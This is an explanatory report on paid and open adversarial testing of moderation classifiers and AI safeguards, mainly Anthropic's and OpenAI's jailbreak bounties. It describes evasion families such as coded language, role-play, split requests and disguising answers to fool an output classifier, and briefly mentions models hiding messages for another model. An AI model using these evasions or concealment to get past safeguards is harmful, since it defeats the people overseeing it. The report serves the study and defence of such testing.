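# Commissioned adversarial testing of content moderation AI

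## How moderation classifiers are evaded and how a commissioned test works

Content moderation means deciding which material may appear on an online service or come out of an AI product. Human moderators do part of this work, and moderation classifiers, which are automated systems that judge whether content breaks a rule, do much of the rest. A bypass is any input that gets forbidden content past a moderation classifier. Operators want to find bypasses before fraudsters or extremists do, so some of them pay or invite outsiders to look for them. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. A commissioned test is red teaming that the system's operator, or a body acting with the operator's consent, has requested and set the terms for.

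Moderation classifiers are used on social platforms and in AI products. On a social platform, they check users' posts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives two examples: a video game forum might screen for posts about cheating, and a review site might screen for fake reviews. In an AI product, they check the user's request and the model's answer. A bypass of an AI model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Developers usually also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, so a jailbreak may have to get past several safeguards.

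Most published measurements of how well such filters resist attack concern AI models, and it isn't clear how far they apply to social platforms. A platform can still remove a post its classifier missed, but a developer cannot take back an answer the user has already copied.

### Building a classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) is an unusually full account, by its builders, of the moderation system that OpenAI ran in 2022 and has since replaced. They first defined eight categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate categories for the most severe forms of the first three. Annotators then labelled example texts by following written instructions. Where the instructions were vague, they used their own judgement, and the inconsistent labels that resulted made the model harder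 to train. The finished classifier was a small language model that gave each text a score for every category.

The main difficulty was finding enough forbidden content to train the classifier. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. So the team used the latest version of the classifier to score a large random sample of real traffic, then sent annotators some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classification was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way received at least one "undesired" label, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. For the rarest categories, the team used GPT-3 to write artificial examples.

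A classifier built like this learns whatever patterns separate the labelled examples, which may differ from the rule the annotators had in mind. An early version marked the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Another gave high hate scores to texts containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The team found the second flaw by red teaming the model in-house before release, and used artificial examples to correct such flaws. Adding 69,000 of these raised the score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Markov and colleagues also acknowledged that the model was "not strong at handling typographical errors and adversarial inputs".

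In September 2024 OpenAI released a successor that handles images as well as text. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that it also does better in languages other than English. The gpt-oss-safeguard models of October 2025 instead take the operator's written policy as an input alongside the content and reason about whether the content violates the policy, so an operator can change the rules without retraining anything. This is slow and expensive, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models.

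A common compromise is to work in stages. OpenAI runs a small, fast classifier to pick out everything that touches on a topic such as biology, and a slower reasoning model reviews only that. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly uses a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity to screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. Working in stages saves a great deal of computing, but content that gets past the first stage never reaches the second, so a tester only has to evade the first.

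### The threshold and its two errors

A classifier outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which the system acts. In its current moderation guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic verdicts, and warns that thresholds may need resetting when the underlying model changes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter, built for Anthropic's models, that does block automatically. It updates its score with every fragment of a word the model produces and cuts the answer off as soon as the score passes the threshold.

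Wherever the threshold lies, the classifier will make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless content that it blocks. A false negative is forbidden content that it lets through. Suppose that a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are forbidden, and that its classifier catches 95% of the forbidden ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
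| 1,000 forbidden messages | 950 | 50 (false negatives) |
| 999,000 harmless messages | 9,990 (false positives) | 989,010 |

The classifier missed only fifty forbidden messages, but it blocked 10,940 messages, fewer than one in eleven of which were forbidden. Its accuracy, the share of all messages that it handled correctly, is 99.0%. A classifier that blocked nothing would score 99.9%. Plain accuracy is therefore close to useless when forbidden content is rare, a problem that Markov and colleagues met when they audited their annotators.

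Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. If a stricter setting caught 99% of the forbidden messages but also blocked 5% of the harmless ones, misses would fall from 50 to 10 and false positives would rise to 49,950. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does. It would be absurd for insults on a forum but might be justified for help with a biological weapon.

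Some operators therefore set the boundary well inside harmless territory, blocking some content that is probably harmless so that less of the harmful content gets through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this zone a safety margin. Claude Fable 5, which the company launched in June 2026, had a larger margin than any model before it. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The margin lies mostly over low-risk dual uses, such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find. In biology, the company blocked almost every query at launch. It redrew the boundary two months later, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Even a small change in the refusal rate can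 affect many requests. The improved classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests.

Many bypasses reach only into the margin and release content that was probably harmless anyway. A narrow bypass goes further but unlocks only one forbidden behaviour. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak, the broadest kind, as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields highly detailed and specific harmful information. They concentrate on these because a novice attempting something like a chemical weapon cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one and needs detailed help at many steps, so a bypass that works on only one question in ten would leave the novice stuck on the rest.

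### What a fixed test set cannot measure

Developers usually report how a classifier does on a fixed collection of labelled examples. OpenAI released such a collection in 2022, and its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives both models an F1 score of 82.9% on it. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were forbidden with the share of forbidden items that were flagged. Such scores are fine for comparing two classifiers on the same examples, but they are less informative about live traffic, partly because they depend on the proportion of forbidden items. The imaginary classifier in the table has an F1 of about 16% on its million messages, but would have 97% on a test set that was half forbidden and half harmless.

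A more serious problem with a fixed test set is that its examples weren't written in response to the classifier's decisions, while an adversary's are. A 95% catch rate is an average over an ordinary mixture of forbidden content, but an adversary works to find the 5% that gets through.

An attacker can evade even an accurate classifier by trying many times. Suppose that a classifier catches each attempt with probability 99% and that attempts are independent. The chance that it catches all of a hundred attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With three hundred attempts, that chance rises to about 95%. To keep it to 5% over a hundred attempts, the classifier would have to catch each attempt with probability of about 99.95%.

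Real attempts are not independent, though, so an attacker's chance of success can be lower or higher than 63%. Resending an identical message normally produces the identical score, so a hundred copies are no more likely to succeed than one. Variants of a single trick also tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, 99 attackers in 100 know only tricks that always fail, and the hundredth knows one that always works. The average catch rate is still 99%, but a randomly chosen attacker now has a 1% chance of success after a hundred tries. Operators can also ban an account long before its hundredth attempt. On the other hand, attackers learn a little from each refusal about where the boundary is, which makes their later attempts better, and they can often reuse a successful bypass and share it with others. The 63% figure illustrates how a small chance of success grows over repeated attempts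 and is not an estimate for any real system.

### Families of evasion

Most known bypasses fall into a few families. Altered spelling keeps a word readable to people but prevents the classifier from recognising it. Coded language substitutes terms that only insiders understand, and these terms change as communities change. Disguised context makes a forbidden request look legitimate by placing it in a story, a role or a profession, for example. Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers in biology to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. Splitting spreads a request over several messages that each look harmless, so a classifier that scores them one at a time has nothing to flag. Changing the language or medium moves the content to where the classifier is weakest or has no coverage. Several categories in OpenAI's moderation guide, for instance, cover only text.

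Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, found in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) that models that withstand single techniques often fail against several in combination. Developers try to prevent this by including the families of evasion techniques in the training data. Sharma and colleagues, for example, translated and paraphrased their training examples, applied known jailbreaking techniques to them, and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a private code with the model. This helps against known families, and a large part of the purpose of a commissioned test is to discover others.

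### The stages of a commissioned test

Commissioned tests follow no standard procedure, but they tend to go through the same stages. The first is to set the scope, which covers the product, the version and the harms to be tested. Ofcom distinguishes open-ended exercises, in which testers look for anything unexpected, from targeted ones that concentrate on a single kind of harm. The scope also sets out any exclusions. For example, OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 excludes jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). The company handles those in private campaigns on particular harms, to which researchers can apply.

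Next the operator names the target content, the forbidden material that testers should try to get through. When Snap tested its image features through HackerOne, a firm that runs such programmes, it began with about a hundred descriptions of images that its rules prohibit. Some targets are legally off limits. UK law makes it a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so a firm cannot ask anyone to test for it directly. This leaves a gap in testing where many people would most want assurance.

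Third, testers need access to a version of the system, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the options. Testing an early model without safeguards reveals its capabilities but not how well its filters work. With a later version that has safeguards switched on, testers can attack the filters before the public can, though it may still lack account bans and other enforcement. Only the released product has all the protections in place, but ordinary users can already access it by then.

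The simplest success criterion is the attack success rate, the proportion of prompts that produce the specified harm. But an answer can get past a filter and still be too vague to help anyone, so Sharma and colleagues scored answers against a list of technical details that a useful one would contain. Under OpenAI's public programme, an attack that hijacks an AI agent must also work at least half the time. ActiveFence, a safety firm that Ofcom describes, grades outputs on a five-point scale. It separately records cases where a model gave a harmless answer only because it failed to understand a dangerous prompt, which a more capable successor might understand.

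Some operators pay testers for their time. OpenAI apparently paid the outside experts who tested GPT-4 about $100 an hour, while Anthropic paid crowdworkers $15 to $20. Other operators pay for results through a bug bounty, a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. Anthropic has offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Snap also ran a bug bounty, and a member of its safety team was surprised at how many of the successful hackers knew little about AI.

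Confidentiality terms govern what testers may tell anyone else. The argument for secrecy is that a little-known bypass becomes a tool for abusers once it leaks, and Ahmad and colleagues call for strict control of such information. They also acknowledge that, as a side effect, testers with their own research or business interests see unreleased models early, which can be an unfair advantage.

Triage means checking each incoming report, judging how serious it is and deciding who acts on it. At OpenAI, the first difficulty is often working out whether an existing policy covers the content. If none does, the company has to decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave.

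After triage, the operator should fix the flaw. It can retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the release. OpenAI strengthened the defences against sexual images in DALL-E, its image generator, before launch, after testers found that "visual synonyms" got past them. But experts told Ofcom that firms struggle with this stage, and that some skip it because they are eager to release. A determined attacker might persist for twenty or more exchanges, but one expert said a firm is less likely to act on a weakness that takes that long to expose, because ordinary users do not behave like that.

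The last stage is the retest. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took the testers' prompts, had GPT-4 generate many more like them, and turned the collection into an automatic test that it could rerun on later versions. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the test set is again fixed, so it can confirm that an old bypass no longer works without revealing much about similar ones.

### Who else looks for bypasses

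Besides commissioned testers, an operator's own staff and uninvited researchers look for ways to evade its classifiers, as do criminals, who intend to use what they find. Staff who red team their own firm's classifiers, as OpenAI's did in the case above, can start earlier and see more of the system than commissioned testers can. But they share the assumptions of the people who built it, and outsiders have some reason to doubt a firm's tests of its own product. Uninvited researchers can publish without anyone's permission. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, tested six popular chatbots on its own initiative. But such researchers may be breaking the terms of service, and they run a personal risk unless the operator offers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, ban or report testers who keep to stated rules.

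A classifier cannot reliably tell a tester's message from an attacker's, and their techniques overlap almost completely. Testing differs from an attack in consent, limits on conduct, and what happens to the findings. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI's public programme requires researchers to attack only their own test accounts and forbids testing that could damage anyone else's. Other sponsors might set different rules. An operator that writes the rules decides which weaknesses testers look for and whether the public hears about the ones they find. Firms, researchers and regulators mostly accept that somebody should attack these filters before criminals do, but they disagree about who should do the testing, on what terms, and who may learn the results.

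## The case for paid, confidential testing run by the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI test their filters in much the same way. The developer chooses outside testers, gives them a list of answers to extract from the model, pays them mainly for results and requires them to keep the work confidential. The reasons are mostly practical. Only the developer can let outsiders attack a filter that it hasn't released yet. It also knows which content worries it most, so it can give testers a fixed set of questions and a mark scheme instead of a vague instruction to look for harm. Confidentiality gives it time to repair a flaw before anyone else learns the method, ideally before the product goes on sale.

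Anthropic made this case in August 2024 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, arguing that models were improving quickly and safeguards had to keep pace. It already ran an invitation-only bug bounty for flaws in its released models. The new programme gave outsiders early access to undeployed safeguards and offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic considered among the most serious weaknesses in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic said it was limiting the programme to invited participants so that it could respond to each report promptly and refine its procedures, and that it planned to open the programme more widely later.

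### Anthropic's first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues report that the programme drew 800 applications. Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's own models, marked each applicant's written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the company invited those with the highest marks. It invited 405 people in total, including six who came in by other routes. Most had some experience of jailbreaking, and a fair number were full-time bug hunters. Only 183 became active, which the team defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times.

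The testers had about two months to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind two prototype classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic told them how the system fitted together. They all tried to get answers to the same ten forbidden queries about CBRN weapons, which the team had selected so that the questions revealed nothing dangerous. They could use any technique. A tester could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got answers to all ten queries, and less for one that got answers to some of them.

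Each query had its own rubric, or checklist of technical details. To write it, the team put the query to a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse, and a language model extracted the main points from the replies. A second model then counted how many of those points appeared in a tester's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. On one query, the unguarded model averaged 9.2 points out of 12, so a tester needed 5.

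HackerOne's staff ran the grader on each report and told the tester which answers had passed, but not the scores. The tester could then resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real attacker wouldn't get this help.

The widely quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. The team divided the usage logs into short blocks and counted those in which each tester had sent a query. It set the block length by comparing the logs with the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. People tend to overstate their own hours, so the true figure may be lower. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, a fifth of what OpenAI apparently paid its GPT-4 experts.

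The testers sent in 113 reports, of which 85 were usable. The result depends on how much detail an answer had to contain:

- At half the unguarded model's level of detail, no report answered all ten queries. Nine reports answered more than six.
- At roughly the same level of detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five queries. Even when the team combined all of a tester's reports, the best tester reached six.

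By either criterion, nobody found a universal jailbreak, but many testers had partial success. The queries also differed greatly in difficulty. At the half-detail threshold, only four reports succeeded against the most resistant query, while more than 30 succeeded against the easiest. A developer that picked ten queries like the easiest one would have got a much worse result from the same classifiers and testers.

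One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the deployment, not the classifier, and leave it out of the headline result, which is reasonable for judging the classifier. But the distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, and the programme was meant to find such faults before launch.

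The most successful reports seem to have exploited weaknesses in the grader more than in the filter. Some testers reworded a forbidden query until it was nearly innocent, and others got the model to write very long answers that earned rubric points through their length. The team read the high-scoring answers and judged many of them much less useful than their scores implied. The headline result therefore looks cautious, because the successes it counts include answers that would have helped nobody. But some of the testers' effort went into a weakness that doesn't matter. Testers were paid once an answer reached half of full detail, so they had little reason to continue, and Sharma and colleagues concede that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

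The team also tried to estimate risk from this result. In its simplified model, making a weapon takes a series of steps, and at each step an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting a partial one. The 60% comes from the best tester's six queries out of ten. If every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten in a ten-step process would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the classifiers could cut the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude when a process has many steps. They rightly call the model illustrative, because it assumes that steps are independent and equally hard, and the queries in the test weren't equally hard. An attacker whose steps resembled the easy queries would have a much better chance than 0.6%.

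A larger limitation was that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. No company could sell a product that refused so much. The programme therefore showed that a very strict filter could withstand a couple of months of paid attacks, but it did not show whether a usable filter could.

The testers' prompts remained useful for comparing versions of the system. When the team replayed a random tenth of them, the prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against the model with no training to refuse, 14% against the ordinary trained model, 2% once the team added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Most failed even against the model with no training to refuse, probably because testers had reworded the queries so heavily that the replies no longer contained what the rubric asked for. An improved and far less strict version of the system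 did even better on the same prompts, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favor it because nobody had designed those prompts to beat it.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic next ran a public online demonstration, from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which players had to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. There was no prize at first, but two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

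Sharma and colleagues count 339 participants, the same number that got past the first level, and more than 300,000 chats. They estimate the effort at about 3,700 hours. The filter held for five days, then four entrants cleared every level on the sixth and seventh. One of them, a team of two, used what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. A second entrant's method was a borderline case because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the player had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two cleared all eight levels using several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic added prizes for the two who had not qualified under the original terms, so the four shared $55,000.

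The most successful methods were of familiar types: encoded text, role-play, innocent words in place of dangerous ones, and planted instructions meant to override the model's own. Participants got past Anthropic's classifiers even though the training data included many such tricks.

The total effort was similar to that of the first programme, or slightly smaller, so it doesn't explain why only one test produced a universal jailbreak. The strictness of the filter probably explains much of the difference. The prototype blocked 44% of all traffic, which left attackers little room. Anthropic then greatly reduced unnecessary refusals, and it presented the demonstration as a trial before deployment, so players presumably faced the more permissive version.

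Feedback was also much faster in the demonstration, where an automatic grader judged answers immediately and a player could keep adjusting an attack until it passed. In the first programme, a tester wrote a report, waited for a verdict and then had one more try. The questions changed too, from ten across all CBRN weapons to eight on chemical weapons, and the first programme had already shown how much the choice of questions matters. Because all these things changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the two results how much each contributed.

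In its commentary, Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. A real attacker has no grader and would have to test an answer by trying to follow it, which is slow and difficult. In normal operation, the company can also watch for accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the filter when it finds a hole. During the week of the demonstration, it left the classifiers unchanged so that players had a fixed target. Both points are fair, but a released product stays open to attack for months, and the people attacking it don't send in their results.

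The grading model refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on the fourth question, apparently because of their content. Anthropic re-marked the affected entries and found that the outcome would have changed for only 0.26% of submissions, so the refusals hardly affect the result.

### The May 2025 bounty and what followed

The next programme went back to invitations. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testers from the 2024 programme took part from the start, and experienced newcomers could apply. By then the company had a specific use for the findings, because the classifiers were to be part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities, calls for these stronger safeguards on more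 capable models.

The bounty ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic updated its announcement to say that the testers would move straight to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, its latest model, and might also test other safety systems. The company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found in public, such as on social media, if the jailbreaks yielded information about biological threats. Testing, which had previously taken place before a launch, now continued after it.

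The announcement of the May bounty contains no results, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports figures for what was probably the same test. The paper covers a classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three successors. The test followed the 2024 protocol but used eight CBRN queries instead of ten. An answer again passed if it scored at least half as many rubric points as the unguarded model's answer. Because few attacks drew passing answers to all eight queries, the team also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew passing answers to more than five.

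| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 at half detail |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 at half detail |
| Two-stage version of the same | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None at full detail |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None at half detail |

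Testers found four universal jailbreaks of the older design at half detail, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. The flaws were of two kinds. In one, testers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and had the model put them together. In the other, they got the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which had no access to the question, did not flag it. The second flaw arose because neither classifier received the whole conversation, and Anthropic replaced the input classifier with one that checks the question and answer together. Testers found only one universal jailbreak of that version, and it took 100 hours.

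Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much such attacks weaken the model, since disguising a request tends to make it less competent. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get a much poorer assistant. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that weakens the model less.

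The team estimated that testers spent 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final production system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester found the only high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and nobody got answers to all eight queries at half detail. Anthropic calls this the strongest result of the four. The data support that, but the vulnerabilities are too few to rule out chance. If the final system had been as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that discoveries are independent.

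The count per query is an awkward measure. The final test averaged more than a hundred queries an hour, so many were probably scripted, and a tester who sends thousands of near-identical attempts lowers the vulnerability rate without making the filter safer. The team did exclude people whose queries the classifiers seldom refused, because it suspected that some had joined for free use of the model.

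The protocol also changed halfway through the series. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, cut the rewards for narrower attacks, replaced four of the eight queries, and gave testers the old queries with their rubrics for practice. The changes were meant to make the testers more effective, which would count in favour of the later systems, but the new queries could push the results either way.

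The most telling result, reported in a footnote, is that a few expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty's paid participants, who were less well equipped, had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as the unguarded model's.

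Anthropic has kept the programme going. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that yields detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Accepted testers get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its live classifiers, and can report at any time. The programme is partly meant to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks as they happen, which a test of the classifier alone would not show. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal reports in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) that the company added a separate bounty for cybersecurity jailbreaks in July 2026.

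### OpenAI's experts and private bounties

OpenAI began with experts and added bounties later. It has had outsiders red team its major models since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for this. Outsiders discover risks nobody had thought of, stress-test existing safeguards and contribute specialist knowledge of fields such as medicine or regional politics. They also make the assessment more independent, which reduces conflicts of interest or at least the appearance of them.

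Testers got past DALL-E's defences with "visual synonyms", requests for one thing that looks like another. This is the clearest example of testing safeguards under pressure, and it supports the case for private testing because OpenAI could respond before launch. It also suggests why a developer would want outside testers. A filter built around words for forbidden things is likely to miss a picture that only resembles them, and the people who built the filter may not think to check.

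In other cases, testers found things that no rule yet covered. Those working on GPT-4o, a model that can speak, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, and OpenAI built safeguards and tests for this. Others discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, which led the company to study whether one model could hide a message for another to read. A bounty with a fixed list of questions would probably have missed both, because a developer can't offer a reward for answering a question it hasn't thought of.

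The company still keeps much of the control over this kind of testing. OpenAI's staff usually decide first what to test, since they have seen the early results, and the outside experts then narrow or widen the plan. The company also chooses which version of the model the experts see and through what interface. Ahmad and colleagues admit that the work is expensive and that it can distress people who spend their days eliciting vile material. They add that as models become more knowledgeable, fewer people are qualified to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

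OpenAI was slower to pay the public for jailbreaks. In 2024 its security bounty excluded problems with a model's content. Researchers could report these through a form, usually for no money, although the company offered a safe harbour to anyone who followed its rules. This changed in July 2025, when OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can act on a user's behalf, in a ten-level challenge on biological and chemical questions. A similar bounty that autumn, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten questions using several different prompts.

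The GPT-5.5 bounty of April 2026 was narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) limited testing to Codex Desktop, one of the company's applications. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got answers to all five biological questions from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI could also choose to pay smaller sums for partial success.

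This definition is strict. Attackers would not qualify for the main prize if they adapted the prompt to each question, or if they got all five answers but set off an alarm. Ruling out attacks that set off an alarm makes sense if OpenAI responds to alarms by closing accounts, because an attack it notices is then less dangerous than one it misses. Requiring a single prompt seems less realistic, because a real attacker can use as many as they need.

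OpenAI invited biological red teamers it had already vetted and considered applications from others. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July 2026 the company made the scheme a permanent private programme, doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope after 27 July (OpenAI, 2026). Testers must still sign the agreement.

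Anthropic's 2024 and May 2025 programmes tested filters before release. OpenAI opened its bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 after releasing them, as it acknowledges in the GPT-5 announcement. Confidentiality still gives OpenAI time to fix a flaw before the method of exploiting it spreads, but in those cases it was too late to fix flaws before launch. The same now applies to much of Anthropic's permanent programme, which mainly targets deployed systems.

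The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March covers AI agents that outsiders can hijack, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions and bans. It excludes general jailbreaks and findings such as a model using rude language or returning information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

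That last condition probably explains much of the exclusion. A leak or a broken ban has a definite cause that an engineer can fix, while a rude reply may be one of countless similar replies with no single cause. Excluding such replies spares triage staff many trivial reports. But someone who finds a serious jailbreak on a subject that no current private campaign covers has no obvious way to be paid for it.

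Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical finding in OpenAI's bug bounty for conventional security flaws can now earn more than three times the company's reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

### What the developer's control costs

The main drawback of an exact target is that the result applies to little else. Both companies have concentrated their jailbreak bounties on weapons, and lately mainly on biology. This is defensible, since a single failure there could be catastrophic. But a bounty on biological questions doesn't measure how well a classifier detects harassment, fraud or encouragement of self-harm, which social platforms have to moderate every day. Sharma and colleagues note that the 2024 results, which concern a chatbot and a preset list of queries, may not carry over to other uses of the model,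 even within the same field.

Selecting testers has a similar effect. Vetting keeps out some people who would misuse what they learned, and scoring applicants on skill should raise the quality of the reports. But selection also excludes people who write poor applications, won't sign a non-disclosure agreement or don't want the company to know who they are, and such people are surely common among real attackers. The experts who broke the two-stage system from outside the bounty show that this difference between testers and attackers can matter.

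The most serious concession concerns the results. Testers in Anthropic's permanent programme may tell others that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's express permission to disclose the test questions, anything about the classifiers, or any jailbreak, even one the company has since fixed. Anthropic decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough to earn a reward, and it may use or publish whatever testers submit. A tester who thinks the company has wrongly dismissed a finding therefore can't show it to anyone else for a second opinion.

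Anthropic has published a good deal of unflattering information, including its defeat in the public demonstration, the weaknesses of its own grader and the experts' success against the two-stage system. OpenAI has been less forthcoming about its biological bounties. When it announced in July 2026 that it was doubling the reward, it did not say whether anyone had won the earlier one. In both cases, the developer decides what outsiders learn and when. If the May 2025 bounty was the source of the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the public waited about eight months to learn that testers had found four universal jailbreaks.

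Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI conclude that red teaming must be paired with "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability", meaning that someone other than the developer should decide how serious a finding must be before the developer has to act on it. Neither company's published bounty terms include such a threshold.

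## The case for open testing by outsiders who may publish

Critics of developer-run testing object mainly to one company making all the decisions. A developer that chooses the testers, the targets and the timing of publication may miss a weakness because nobody it hired thought to look for it. It may also keep quiet about one that would embarrass it. These critics want people outside the company to be able to test released products without asking permission, and to publish what they find.

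*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument at length. Many of its 23 authors had tested AI models themselves. The paper credits independent researchers with discovering that safeguards are weaker in less widely spoken languages, that persuasion can work as an attack, and that customers could undo a model's safety training through a company's own customisation service. In March 2024 the authors wrote an open letter calling for such work to be protected. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

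Reasonable evidence suggests that developers' own choices leave gaps in testing. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers involve outsiders before release mostly where this suits their internal risk priorities. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI decides which members of its red-teaming network get which work, and some may contribute only five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues report an impression that researchers who know somebody at OpenAI get into its programmes more easily.

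The charge that developers bury findings is harder to prove, because outsiders rarely learn of suppressed findings. Anthropic has published its own defeats, which counts somewhat against the charge. Critics reply that nobody should have to rely on a company's candour. They cite the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which said that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework".

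### What deters outside testers

The first deterrent is the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others forbade users to jailbreak their models or get round their safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to stop abusers, but the terms also cover researchers, and a company can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing. Closing an account can also end a researcher's other projects that depend on the same model.

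The group knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check how serious these cases were. It describes only one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation and kept hundreds of dollars in fees he had paid. Of the seven companies the group examined, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of having an appeals process.

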